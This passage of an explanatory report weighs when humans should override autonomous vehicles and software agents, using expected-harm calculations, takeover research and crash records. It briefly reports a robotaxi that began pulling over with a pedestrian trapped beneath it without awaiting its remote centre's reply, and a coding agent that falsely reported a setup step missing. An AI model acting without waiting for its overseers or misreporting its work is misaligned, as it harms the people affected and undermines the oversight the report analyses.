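# When to override an autonomous system: weighing the expected harm of the machine's plan against that of the human alternative

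## What an override decision compares

Most autonomous systems run with a person in the background. Pilots monitor an airliner's autopilot, driverless taxi companies staff remote control rooms, and an engineer can usually halt a software agent that is editing code. An override is a human act that cancels or replaces what such a system is doing or is about to do. Deciding whether to override means comparing the course of events the machine would bring about with the one the person would.

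For example, a driverless shuttle on a two-way street may come up behind a lorry stopped in its lane. The shuttle slows down, and a control-room screen shows that it is about to pass the lorry in the oncoming lane. A remote supervisor watching through the shuttle's cameras can let it proceed, stop it, or drive it past the lorry herself. Deciding when a vehicle may enter the opposing lane to get round an obstruction is one of the judgements that may fall to remote staff, according to Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, which draws on more than 25 years of work on self-driving safety.

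The machine's plan is what the shuttle will do if nobody intervenes, which is to pull out, pass, and pull back in. The human alternative is what would actually happen after an override, including any errors the person makes. Here it is the pass the supervisor would drive from a chair over a video link, which is easy to confuse with the slow, tidy pass she may imagine.

A fallback is the action a system takes when it stops pursuing its task, such as halting or pulling over. European type-approval rules require a fully automated vehicle that reaches the limits of its design conditions to perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre" and end up in a "minimal risk condition". The human alternative is often the fallback itself, because the supervisor presses stop and the software determines how the vehicle comes to rest. A fallback does not always minimise risk, so it needs assessing like any other option.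 Koopman recounts how a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, misclassified the crash, and began pulling over with the pedestrian still underneath. It had alerted its remote centre but did not wait for a reply.

The shuttle's supervisor is a human on the loop. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) distinguishes her from a human in the loop, who influences most or all of a system's decisions, and from a human out of the loop, who rarely or never monitors it. Overriding matters most in her position because the system works without her, but she is still close enough to intervene.

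### Veto, interruption and manual control

A supervisor can stop a manoeuvre by vetoing it or by interrupting it. A veto cancels the manoeuvre before it starts, so the shuttle stays behind the lorry while its passengers wait. Pressing the same button a few seconds later interrupts the manoeuvre midway and may leave the shuttle standing in the oncoming lane. A supervisor who would have been right to veto can therefore be wrong to interrupt, even if her opinion of the machine's plan has not changed. If she takes manual control instead, she has to steer and brake until she can hand the task back.

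Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, ranks interventions by how much planning they require from the person. The lowest level includes pausing a process and letting it resume, as when a driver pauses an automatic parking manoeuvre until preschoolers have passed, and rejecting a single decision, such as a warehouse system's order for new stock. Temporarily taking over fine control is one level higher. Herrmann derived these levels from a theory of how people plan actions and did not test them, so they describe the options better than they predict workload.

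His distinction between an intervention and an emergency stop matters more in practice. As he uses the terms, the system resumes by itself after an intervention, but somebody has to restart it after an emergency stop. He gives the example of lorry drivers who switch off a brake assistant because cars joining the motorway keep triggering it, and who sometimes forget to switch it on again. If one of them later runs into the back of a queue, that collision counts towards the harm of the human alternative, even though the override happened miles earlier and went well.

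The law and the operator determine which of these acts a supervisor can perform. Under the French rule, set out in the French Ministry for Transportation's *Elements for characterizing remote intervention functions* (2024), a remote operator may activate or deactivate the system, tell it to perform, modify or interrupt a manoeuvre, and approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but the vehicle's software does all the driving. EU rules likewise bar the remote intervention operator from driving a fully automated vehicle. Under those rules, the shuttle's supervisor can veto or interrupt a manoeuvre but cannot steer. In Germany, an amendment before the Bundestag described "technical supervision" as assessing an alternative manoeuvre and then clearing the vehicle for it, which is the right order.

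American operators use remote staff differently. Tesla's remote staff have driven its robotaxis directly. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had not used remote driving and that its staff make recommendations the software can accept or reject, according to UA.News's *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. Such recommendations are advice, and would be overrides only if the software had to comply.

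### Why a risky plan is not enough

Passing a lorry in the oncoming lane is risky because a car may come round the bend or the lorry's driver may step down from the cab. To work out how risky the plan is, the supervisor would have to multiply the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The total is the plan's expected harm. A rare head-on collision may contribute less to this total than a frequent scraped mirror, or far more, depending on how rare the collision is.

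An override reduces expected harm only if the human alternative has a lower total expected harm than the machine's plan, so both totals need to be estimated. The riskiness of the machine's plan would justify an override by itself only if the alternative were close to harmless. People can assume this without noticing, particularly when the alternative is stopping. But a shuttle that has stopped behind a lorry can still be hit from behind, and its passengers may get out into traffic.

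*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), a paper on when machines should refuse instructions, acknowledges that human overrides "can introduce their own safety issues". Tesla's crash reports to the US road safety regulator include examples. In July 2025, according to Electrek (2026), a news site that covers electric vehicles, one of the company's robotaxis would not move forward and the safety monitor on board asked for support. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, and drove the car up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator took over to help with navigation and hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Electrek had counted five collisions under remote control by October 2026, according to UA.News. In the two latest, robotaxis nudged a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph and a dumpster at about 1 mph.

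These crashes were minor, and their rate is unknown because Tesla does not disclose how often its remote operators step in. They show that the human alternative can do harm, but not how often it does, or whether it does so more often than the software would have in the same situations. Delay on the link between operator and vehicle may have contributed. The Swiss Association for Autonomous Mobility reports this delay as a key challenge in on-site tests with an operator directly controlling the vehicle.

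A good general safety record doesn't let the supervisor skip the comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo vehicles with no driver on board had police-reportable crashes at a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. That is a good reason not to presume that the human option is safer, but it doesn't settle what to do about the lorry. The figure averages over all driving, while supervisors think about overriding in unusual situations, when the software may be doing much worse than its average. The study's human drivers were also in their own cars, and a remote operator who has just looked up from another screen may be a much worse driver than they were on average.

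The same comparison comes up with software. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) describe a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to read a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing, even though the file it had inspected contained that step. A supervisor who sees the failed read could take over, check the agent's next claims more carefully, or let it carry on. Yan and colleagues model this choice mathematically, weighing the benefits of the work against the costs of operating, supervising, bearing risk and handing control back and forth. They allow for errors while a human is directing the work, but they frame the problem as a choice between a "costly but reliable" human and a cheaper machine. In the shuttle's case, the supervisor would also need to find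 out how reliable the human is.

### Two errors, and only one visible path

A supervisor can make two kinds of error. A wrong override is an intervention that leads to more harm than the machine's plan would have caused, such as halting the shuttle halfway through a pass that would have gone fine, so that an oncoming van hits it. A missed override is a failure to intervene when intervening would have reduced harm. The supervisor makes this error if she lets the shuttle pull out in front of a van that she could see but the software could not detect, when she had time to stop the shuttle.

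*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) uses nearly the same pair. Participants read short stories about cars with a main driver and a standby driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. In a "Bad Intervention", the main driver is correctly staying on course and the standby driver swerves into a pedestrian. In a "Missed Intervention", the main driver is heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver does nothing. The labels are certain because the experimenters wrote the stories, including what would have happened if the standby driver had acted differently.

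Real incidents come without that part. Once the supervisor stops the shuttle, nobody will ever see the pass it was about to make, and once she lets it go, nobody will see the stop. What remains is usually open to more than one reading:

| What happened | What it may have been |
|---|---|
| Override, no harm | A rescue, or a needless interruption |
| Override, then harm | A wrong override, or the lesser of two harms |
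| No override, then harm | A missed override, or harm that no override would have reduced |
| No override, no harm | Neither error, since there was no harm to reduce |

Crash reports cover the cases in the two middle rows. A crash that an operator prevented produces no report, so a list of collisions under remote control will make operators look worse than they are, and the size of that bias cannot be calculated from the list.

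Sometimes it is easy to guess what would have happened without the override. The robotaxi that ended up in the fence would not move before the override, and if it had stayed still it would not have climbed the kerb. This is about as certain as we can be that a real override was wrong, and even here another vehicle might have hit the stationary car.

Both errors are defined by results, which depend partly on luck. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, and sent remote assistance a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while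 its stop arms were still out. Because the agent was responding to a prompt, this was not strictly an override. There was no crash, but the answer was still bad because it raised the expected harm to the children at the kerb. A supervisor can also pick the option with the lower expected harm and see it turn out worse. Her decision should be judged on what she could have known when she made it, so a "wrong override" may still have been a good decision.

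### The operator's question and the designer's

The supervisor has to decide what to do now about this one lorry. The designer decided earlier whether the control room would have a steering wheel, and set rules for how the shuttle may behave around any stopped vehicle, including whether it must wait for approval before crossing the centre line.

Herrmann illustrates the difference between intervention and reconfiguration with an office coffee machine. Turning a knob to get more water in one cup is an intervention, while changing the preset amount for everybody is a reconfiguration, which is worth considering when nearly everybody turns the knob. By the same reasoning, if supervisors veto nearly every pass on a certain street, the designer should look at the rule for that street. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, find a similar division in US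 policy on autonomous weapons and vehicles. Direct control concerns how much a system depends on a human, for instance whether an operator can override its decision. Indirect control concerns how much people can trust the system's performance, which they establish beforehand through design and testing.

An operator deciding whether to interrupt and a designer deciding whether to allow interruptions both compare expected harm, but they can reach conflicting answers. The operator can see a danger that the rules don't cover, such as a child beside the lorry. The designer can study thousands of runs and may learn that operators who felt sure they should interrupt were mostly wrong. A rule against interrupting could then reduce harm overall but cause it in a case where the operator was right.

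The designer also determines how hard the operator's job is. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (2022) treats the difficulty of controlling a system as a risk in itself. The factors it lists include how easily a supervisor can spot a situation that needs intervention and switch from observing to acting. If the control room's display shows the shuttle's planned move only after its wheels have turned, the operator can no longer veto it, and the designer is responsible for some of the missed overrides that follow.

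### Harm and the other reasons for human authority

The measure throughout this report is harm, which includes injury, damage and, where they matter, lesser losses such as delay. People also want humans in charge for reasons this measure doesn't cover.

Koopman objects to remote assistance largely because it weakens accountability. Companies say that the computer is driving and the human only advises, so a person whose bad advice causes a crash may not be held responsible. Blame can also change when the harm does not. In the missed-intervention stories of Awad and colleagues, a pedestrian dies whichever kind of car is involved, but the average blame rating for the machine side was about 76 when the car was fully autonomous and about 60 when a human on standby also failed to prevent the death.

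Legitimacy is another reason for human control. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which Firlej and Taeihagh examine, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Someone can believe that a human should decide whether to use force even if a machine's decisions would cause fewer casualties. This argument may also justify giving the supervisor authority over the shuttle, but she cannot use it to work out whether exercising that authority in the case of this lorry will leave anyone better off.

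## The basic calculation

To decide whether to take over from the shuttle, the supervisor needs to estimate the expected harm of letting it continue and of driving it herself. The figures here are invented, and harm is measured in arbitrary units, with a scraped mirror counting as 5 and a head-on collision as 150. Suppose that if the shuttle passes the lorry on its own, it has a 1 in 10 chance of scraping a mirror and a 1 in 100 chance of a head-on collision. The expected harm of its plan is then 0.5 plus 1.5, or 2.0. If the supervisor would halve both chances by driving, the expected harm of the human alternative is 1.0.

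Let D be the machine's expected harm minus the human's, which is 1.0 here. If taking over caused no harm itself and always worked, she should override whenever D is above zero.

But trying to take over can itself cause harm. The shuttle may jolt its passengers as control passes to the supervisor, and she has to stop watching her other vehicles. This expected harm, h, is 0.3 in the example, and it applies as soon as she tries to take over, even if she never gets control.

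A remote operator who tries to take over may well not get control, because the video link can connect too late or the software can fail to release the steering. People can have the same problem with software agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of what goes wrong between people and such agents, has a category for cases where someone recognises a problem and tries to stop the agent or take over, but does not regain control. The takeover success probability, p, is the chance that an attempt takes effect in time.

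Suppose for now that a failed attempt simply leaves the machine's plan running. An attempt then saves D with probability p and otherwise saves nothing, so on average it saves p times D. It costs h either way. The override is worth attempting when

pD > h, which is the same as D > h/p.

With p at 0.6, the threshold h/p is 0.5, and the shuttle's D of 1.0 exceeds it. Adding up the expected harm gives the same answer. The attempt itself adds 0.3, the 60% chance of success adds 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6, and the 40% chance of failure adds 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.8. The total is 1.7, compared with 2.0 for leaving the shuttle alone. With p at 0.25, the threshold rises to 1.2 and the total to 2.05, so the supervisor should let the shuttle carry on, even though she would do the pass better.

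We can read h/p as the average harm from takeover attempts per successful override. At p = 0.25, one success takes four attempts on average, which together cause a harm of 1.2. Having a human in control must reduce harm by at least that much to justify the override.

If D is negative, no value of p justifies the override, and a more reliable takeover button only makes a bad decision take effect more often. If D is positive, h is close to zero and failure is harmless, almost any p justifies an attempt. For example, a passenger loses nothing by pulling an emergency handle that probably doesn't work.

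### When a failed attempt makes things worse

Failed attempts often add harm. The brakes may respond to the supervisor while the steering doesn't, which would leave the shuttle standing in the oncoming lane. Suppose this raises the expected harm after a failed attempt from 2.0 to 4.0. With p still at 0.6, the failures now contribute 0.4 × 4.0 = 1.6, and the total is 2.5. That is more than the 2.0 from leaving the shuttle alone, so the override is no longer worth attempting.

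To include this in the rule, let L be the extra harm of a failed attempt compared with never having tried. The override pays when

pD > h + (1 − p)L.

In the example L is 2.0, so p would have to be above 0.77 for the override to be worthwhile, compared with 0.3 when failure was harmless. L can also be negative, because a failed takeover that slows the shuttle down may still do some good.

Raising p from 0.6 to 0.75 would reduce the total from 2.5 to 2.05, which is still slightly worse than doing nothing. Making failures harmless while leaving p at 0.6 would reduce it to 1.7. So whoever builds the control room can do better by spending money on making failed takeovers harmless than on making them less frequent.

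### When control can change hands more than once

So far we have treated the override as a single choice, but a supervisor can try again after a failed attempt, or take over and hand control back a minute later. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) derive the same kind of threshold for a system that changes over time. They call their method Flip-Team.

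Banik and Hovakimyan divide a task into time steps. At each step either the human or the machine is in control, and the running cost depends on which one it is and how far the system is from where it should be. The calculation centers on two value functions, which give the expected total cost from now until the end of the task if the human has control now and if the machine does. Both assume that the human and the machine make the best switching decisions from then on. To calculate them, Banik and Hovakimyan start at the last step, where no decisions remain, and work backwards.

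In this setting, D is the machine's value function minus the human's, evaluated one step ahead. Both the machine's plan and the human alternative therefore include the option of switching control to the other later.

The machine can also ask the human to take over, which has its own cost, a. If the human acts at the same time, the transfer always succeeds. While the machine is in control, three courses of action are worth considering:

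- Retain: leave the machine in control, at no switching cost.
- Override: the human tries alone. This costs h and works with probability p.
- Agreed handoff: both act. This costs h + a and always works.

*Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) gives the full proof, which compares these costs in pairs. Override beats retain when D is at least h/p, as in the shuttle's case. An agreed handoff removes the 1 − p chance of failure, which saves (1 − p)D on average, but adds the cost a. It therefore beats override when D exceeds a/(1 − p). As D grows, the best choice moves from retain to override to agreed handoff.

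For the shuttle, suppose a is 0.6, perhaps because the software has to slow down abruptly before it can offer control. With p = 0.6 and h = 0.3, the override regime runs from D = 0.5 to D = 1.5. Keeping the human's expected harm at 1.0 and varying the machine's gives these totals:

| Machine's expected harm | Retain | Override | Agreed handoff | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.40 | 1.46 | 1.90 | Retain |
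| 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.90 | Override |
| 3.0 | 3.00 | 2.10 | 1.90 | Agreed handoff |

The override regime exists only if its lower edge is below its upper edge. Setting h/p ≤ a/(1 − p) and rearranging gives Banik and Hovakimyan's lower bound on p:

p ≥ h/(h + a).

The bound exists because a sure handoff causes harm of h + a, while a successful lone takeover causes harm of h/p on average. If p is so low that h/p exceeds h + a, it makes more sense to arrange a handoff than to keep trying to take the controls. The bound, which is one third for the shuttle, applies only where an agreed handoff is available. If the software cannot offer control, the supervisor compares D with h/p instead, and an override can be worthwhile at a much lower p.

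Below the bound, Banik and Hovakimyan's conditions for a handoff can be met even when the handoff is not worthwhile. Their proof never compares an agreed handoff directly with leaving the machine in control. Since the handoff adds a loss of h + a and avoids a loss of D, it is worthwhile only when D is greater than h + a. With h = 0.3, a = 0.2 and p = 0.4, their conditions are met once D passes 0.33, but the handoff is worthwhile only when D is above 0.5.

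Once the human has control of the shuttle, she should hand it back only if the machine's expected cost is lower than hers by more than h + a, or 0.9. So when D is between −0.9 and 0.5, whoever has control should keep it. Two supervisors facing the same street and lorry could correctly reach opposite conclusions about who should drive if one has already taken control and the other has not.

### The quadrotor simulation

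Banik and Hovakimyan tested their method on a simulated four-rotor drone that could only move up and down. It started above its target altitude and had three seconds, divided into 30 steps, to descend to it. Both controllers were software. The "human" one corrected errors quickly but incurred a high penalty at each step, while the "autonomous" one was slower and incurred a lower penalty. With h at 0.3 and a at 0.2, the lower bound on p was 0.6. They set p by hand to 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the next thirteen and 0.4 for the last eight, to imitate an operator who pays most attention in the middle of the descent.

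Flip-Team was compared with three simpler strategies over 1,000 simulated descents. One of these strategies gave control to the human whenever the drone's error exceeded a fixed limit.

| Strategy | Average total cost | Average switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine throughout | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human throughout | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Human when error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
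| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% below that of constant human control and 11% below that of constant machine control. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35% and 47%, but these do not match its results table, so it is better to use the smaller figures. Banik and Hovakimyan also report, puzzlingly, that the best policy had the human continually trying to override in the early steps. At that stage p was 0.3, and by their own bound an override could not have been the best choice.

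Banik and Hovakimyan found that taking over whenever the machine was doing badly was worse than never taking over at all. They blame unnecessary transitions, but that strategy switched about half as often as Flip-Team did, so the number of switches cannot explain the result. The timing of the switches may explain it. In their model, the penalty for taking over grows with the square of the drone's error, so a strategy that waits for a large error takes over when the penalty is highest. Whether the penalty for a real takeover grows this way depends on the system. It seems plausible for a vehicle that is already swerving, and less so for a coding agent that has paused between steps.

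The simulation shows that the rule can beat simpler strategies when its assumptions hold. It is weak evidence about actual supervisors, because no people took part and Banik and Hovakimyan left calibrating p on real operators to future work.

Anyone who tries this has to decide what p means. In *Flip-Team*, p is the chance that an intervention succeeds once the human has decided to attempt it, which is the meaning the shuttle calculation needs. In the quadrotor paper, p is the human's "override propensity", or how likely she is to intervene at all, and the paper proposes estimating it by counting how often she does. These can be very different numbers. Suppose a supervisor had 100 opportunities to override and tried twice, succeeding both times. The count gives p = 0.02, and with h = 0.3 the threshold becomes 15. But since both attempts worked, the threshold should be close to 0.3. Using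 the count as p in this calculation would discourage a supervisor from intervening because she had rarely needed to before.

### Which inputs change the answer

In the original example, with p = 0.6 and harmless failures, attempting the override saved 0.3. Changing one input at a time shows how far each can move before the saving disappears:

| Input | Value in the example | Override stops paying at | Change |
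|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's expected harm | 2.0 | 1.5 | −25% |
| Harm after a failed attempt | 2.0 | 2.75 | +38% |
| Human's expected harm | 1.0 | 1.5 | +50% |
| Takeover success probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | −50% |
| Takeover cost | 0.3 | 0.6 | +100% |

The estimate of what the machine would do is the least reliable. The machine's expected harm falls to 1.5 if the chance of a head-on collision is 1 in 150 instead of 1 in 100, and no supervisor can tell these apart by looking at a screen. Small errors also add up. If the machine's harm and p are each 12% lower than she thinks, and the human's harm and h are each 12% higher, the saving almost disappears.

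Whatever the percentages, the threshold is h divided by p, so changes in p matter most when p is low. For the shuttle, a fall in p from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the threshold from 0.33 to 0.5, whereas a fall from 0.3 to 0.1 raises it from 1.0 to 3.0.

When an agreed handoff is also available, whether overriding is worthwhile can depend sharply on p. Banik and Hovakimyan varied p from 0.1 to 0.9 in a simple simulated system where the lower bound was 0.636. Below the bound, overriding was never the best choice. It first became worthwhile at around 0.68, and at 0.9 it was the best choice in 32 of 40 time steps. In a second simulation, of a vehicle keeping to its lane, their method cut the worst-case cost by 18.65% compared with leaving the machine in control, but constant human control already cut it by 17.64%. With the costs they chose, p was 0.6, below the bound of two thirds, so a lone override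 could never have been the best choice, and any useful takeovers must have been agreed handoffs.

The takeover cost, h, affects how often control should change hands. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020) describes an algorithm that learned by trial and error when to give a human driver control of a simulated car. It came to rely on the machine in light traffic and the human in heavier traffic. When the researchers removed the penalties for switching and for using the human, it called on the human more often in heavy traffic. Anyone who leaves out h will likewise tend to recommend too many overrides. In *Shared Autonomy*, a short description of a demonstration, Banik and Hovakimyan include h but leave out p. They say control should pass to the human when the AI's expected cost exceeds the human's by more than the switching penalty. This rule is correct only if takeovers always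 work.

Accurate averages can give the wrong answer if the inputs are related. Suppose the road is clear half the time, when the shuttle's plan has an expected harm of 0.5 and takeovers succeed 90% of the time. In the other half a van is coming, the plan's expected harm is 3.5, and takeovers succeed only 30% of the time because there is less time to act. The average harm is still 2.0 and the average success rate is still 0.6, so the simple calculation gives an expected harm of 1.7 for attempting the override. But the takeovers now mostly succeed when they aren't needed. Calculating each situation separately and averaging the results gives 2.15, which is worse than the 2.0 from leaving the shuttle alone. A supervisor who cannot see whether a van is coming should not use the average success rate from easy conditions.

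### Harms that do not share a scale

The calculation needs every harm in the same units. For the shuttle, a head-on collision counted as much as 30 scraped mirrors, and a different ratio could have reversed the answer. The quadrotor's total cost also depends on a choice of ratios. Banik and Hovakimyan add tracking error, energy and the operator's mental effort into one number, which is convenient for a controller, but someone has to decide how much effort is worth a metre of error.

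Choosing a ratio is sometimes unnecessary. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) sorts collisions into severity classes based on the likelihood of injury and reports the number in each. If an override lowers the expected number of collisions in every class and has few other drawbacks, it is better however the classes are weighted.

If overriding lowers some harms and raises others, the supervisor can work out the ratio at which they would balance. Suppose stopping an autonomous shuttle reduces the chance of a serious injury by 1 in 10,000 and delays ten passengers by two minutes each. Over 10,000 such stops, this would prevent one injury and add 200,000 passenger-minutes of delay, or about 139 days. Most people would accept that trade-off without needing an exact exchange rate between injury and delay. When the trade-off is closer, the arithmetic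 can't settle a disagreement, but it can show what the disagreement is about.

### Probabilities without data

The supervisor also needs probabilities, and for rare events there may be nothing to base them on. Tesla, for example, does not disclose how often its remote operators take over its cars. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), an operator helping a car out of a dead-end road in May 2026 drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. This was one of five known collisions under remote control, which would be a rate of 5% if operators had taken over 100 times, but 0.005% if they had taken over 100,000 times.

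Simulation can partly reconstruct what the machine would have done without the override. Schwall and colleagues used it to study Waymo's test cars, which covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. When an operator took over, they restarted the same software in simulation from the same position and speed, using the recorded sensor data. If the car's simulated path overlapped with that of another road user, they modelled how that person would have braked or swerved. In more than 99.9% of cases the simulation showed no contact. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts. The whole dataset, which also included 65,000 driverless miles, had 18 actual contacts.

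Operators took over for many reasons, and only a tiny fraction of those were to do with safety, so the results don't show that 99.9% of these overrides were wrong. The remaining 0.1% may also contain most of the harm. Each simulated road user reacted in one fixed way, so the simulation showed whether contact occurred but not how likely it was. Waymo also built the behaviour models itself, and Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive".

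A more direct method for software agents is to run the same tasks with and without intervention. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, did this with an AI "critic" that watched an agent at work and stepped in when it predicted failure. They counted recoveries, where the intervention rescued a task the agent would have failed, and disruptions, where it spoiled a task the agent would have completed. If r is the share of failing tasks that the intervention rescues and d is the share of successful tasks that it spoils, intervening helps when the agent's failure rate is above d/(r + d). This condition gives the sign of D when every failed task counts as the same harm.

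In a pilot of 50 simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the break-even failure rate was about 82%. The agent failed about 89% of the time, so intervention should have helped slightly. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version of the intervention raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. On a set of question-answering tasks, every version lowered a different agent's success rate from 64% to below 39%. The critic predicted failure well, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, but its predictions estimated only the machine's side of D, and the interventions often made things worse.

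The critic was software, so we can't draw conclusions about human supervisors from these rates. The method could be used with people, as long as the tasks can be repeated without hurting anyone. The shuttle's encounter with the lorry can't be repeated, so its supervisor will usually have to use rough ranges instead of probabilities.

### Comparing the machine with an ideal human

People can easily underestimate the expected harm of the human alternative if they imagine a driver who is always alert. Engineers sometimes deliberately choose such a driver as a benchmark. Waymo (2022), for example, tests its software in simulation against NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. This is a demanding standard for approving a machine, because software that matches it does better than many real drivers.

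In an override decision, the ideal-driver standard is too lenient because it makes the human alternative look safer than it is. Suppose the supervisor's real expected harm is 1.0, an ideal driver's would be 0.4, and p is 0.25. The override's expected harm is then 2.05, slightly worse than the machine's 2.0, but using the ideal driver's figure would lower it to 1.9 and make the override look better.

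A crash in Mountain View, California, in October 2018 shows how large the gap can be. According to Waymo's collision report (2018), its test car was travelling at about 21 mph in self-driving mode when a car to its left began moving into its lane to get round a box truck. The test driver took control and steered right. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just moved into the right-hand lane to overtake. The test car and the motorcycle collided, and the motorcyclist reported injuries.

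Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) says that this driver did not see the motorcycle, which an ideal driver would have known was there. It also says that, in the company's simulation, the software would have avoided the collision by slowing down and shifting slightly within its lane. If that is right, the driver was wrong to override it. Waymo has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the post does not give enough detail to check it. But the driver's mistake doesn't depend on the simulation. He was a trained professional sitting in the car, with a better view than any remote supervisor gets, and the expected harm of his taking over still has to include the chance that he misses a motorcycle.

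## How well people do when they intervene

An override can go wrong because the person carries it out badly or should have left the case to the machine. The Waymo test driver in Mountain View may have made both mistakes. Researchers have mostly studied the two mistakes separately. Experiments on automated driving measure how quickly and smoothly people take the controls, while studies of judges, merchants and office staff measure whether they choose the right recommendations to overrule.

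### Taking the controls after a long time watching

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial plant erodes the skills its operators need when the automation fails. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent her shifts watching the automation may control the plant like a beginner. She will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from her own last adjustment.

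A supervisor who intervenes needs an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act at once must decide with very little information. Hours of watching beforehand may not help much. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happened.

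These problems get worse as automation improves, because operators get less practice when the system is more reliable. When they do have to take over, something has probably gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would work.

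Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by a few earlier studies. It gives a reason to expect a supervisor who takes over to cause more harm than a practised operator would, but not a way to work out how much more. The effect will differ between jobs. The shuttle's supervisor, for example, probably drives her own car, so she won't have forgotten how to steer, but she may have had little practice steering over a video link.

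### How quickly drivers respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how long drivers of automated cars took to intervene after a request from the car or a critical event on the road. Almost all the studies used driving simulators. The average was 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles. A shuttle travelling at 15 mph covers about 18 metres in that time.

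Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experimental conditions. The slowest seems to come from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which the drivers had no reason to hurry. Takeover time therefore depends on how long people choose to take as well as how fast they can be. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing something else that needed their eyes. Age had no consistent effect.

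An average takeover time can obscure the slow responses that matter most for safety. Liang and colleagues point out that takeover times are typically skewed, with some drivers taking much longer than the rest. Suppose ten supervisors take 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 3.0, 4.2 and 6.5 seconds, an average of 2.72 seconds. If the shuttle enters the oncoming lane after 3.5 seconds, two of the ten will be too late to keep it out. The takeover success probability is therefore at most 0.8, although the average alone might suggest that nearly everyone would succeed.

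Takeover times in simulators may also differ from those on the road. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars, and the averages for the four manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. A remote supervisor has to add the delay on her video link to whichever figure she uses.

The larger problem in applying this research to overrides is that in most of it the car asks the driver to take over, so the machine has already detected that something is wrong. People often have to override a machine that has raised no alarm. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that many interventions by drivers of partly automated cars have no takeover request to measure from, so it times the driver's first action relative to the moment the automation disengages. This shows how drivers move from watching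 to driving, but not how long a danger was visible before they noticed it. The shuttle's supervisor may take longer to notice a danger than to respond to it.

### Fast takeovers and good takeovers

Liang and colleagues measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually identify by a steering movement of more than about two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. At that point the driver has begun to control the car, but may be controlling it badly. Martens and Zhang (2020) warned in their talk *Transition from automated to manual driving* that their meta-analysis measured takeover time, not the quality of the takeover, and that an average won't reveal collisions because they are outliers.

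A quick takeover can be a bad sign. Liang and colleagues report that drivers given little time respond fast but tend to overreact, while those given more time respond later and perform better. Extra time helps only up to a point. If the request to take over comes very early, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it.

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes mixed evidence on whether people take over better when they know what is going on around them. More aware drivers put their hands back on the wheel sooner, but in complex situations they did not always take control sooner, and they did not necessarily steer or brake better. Mental load and stress seem to matter more. If so, giving a control-room supervisor fewer vehicles to watch may help her more than giving her a detailed picture of the street.

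### Overruling a faulty risk score

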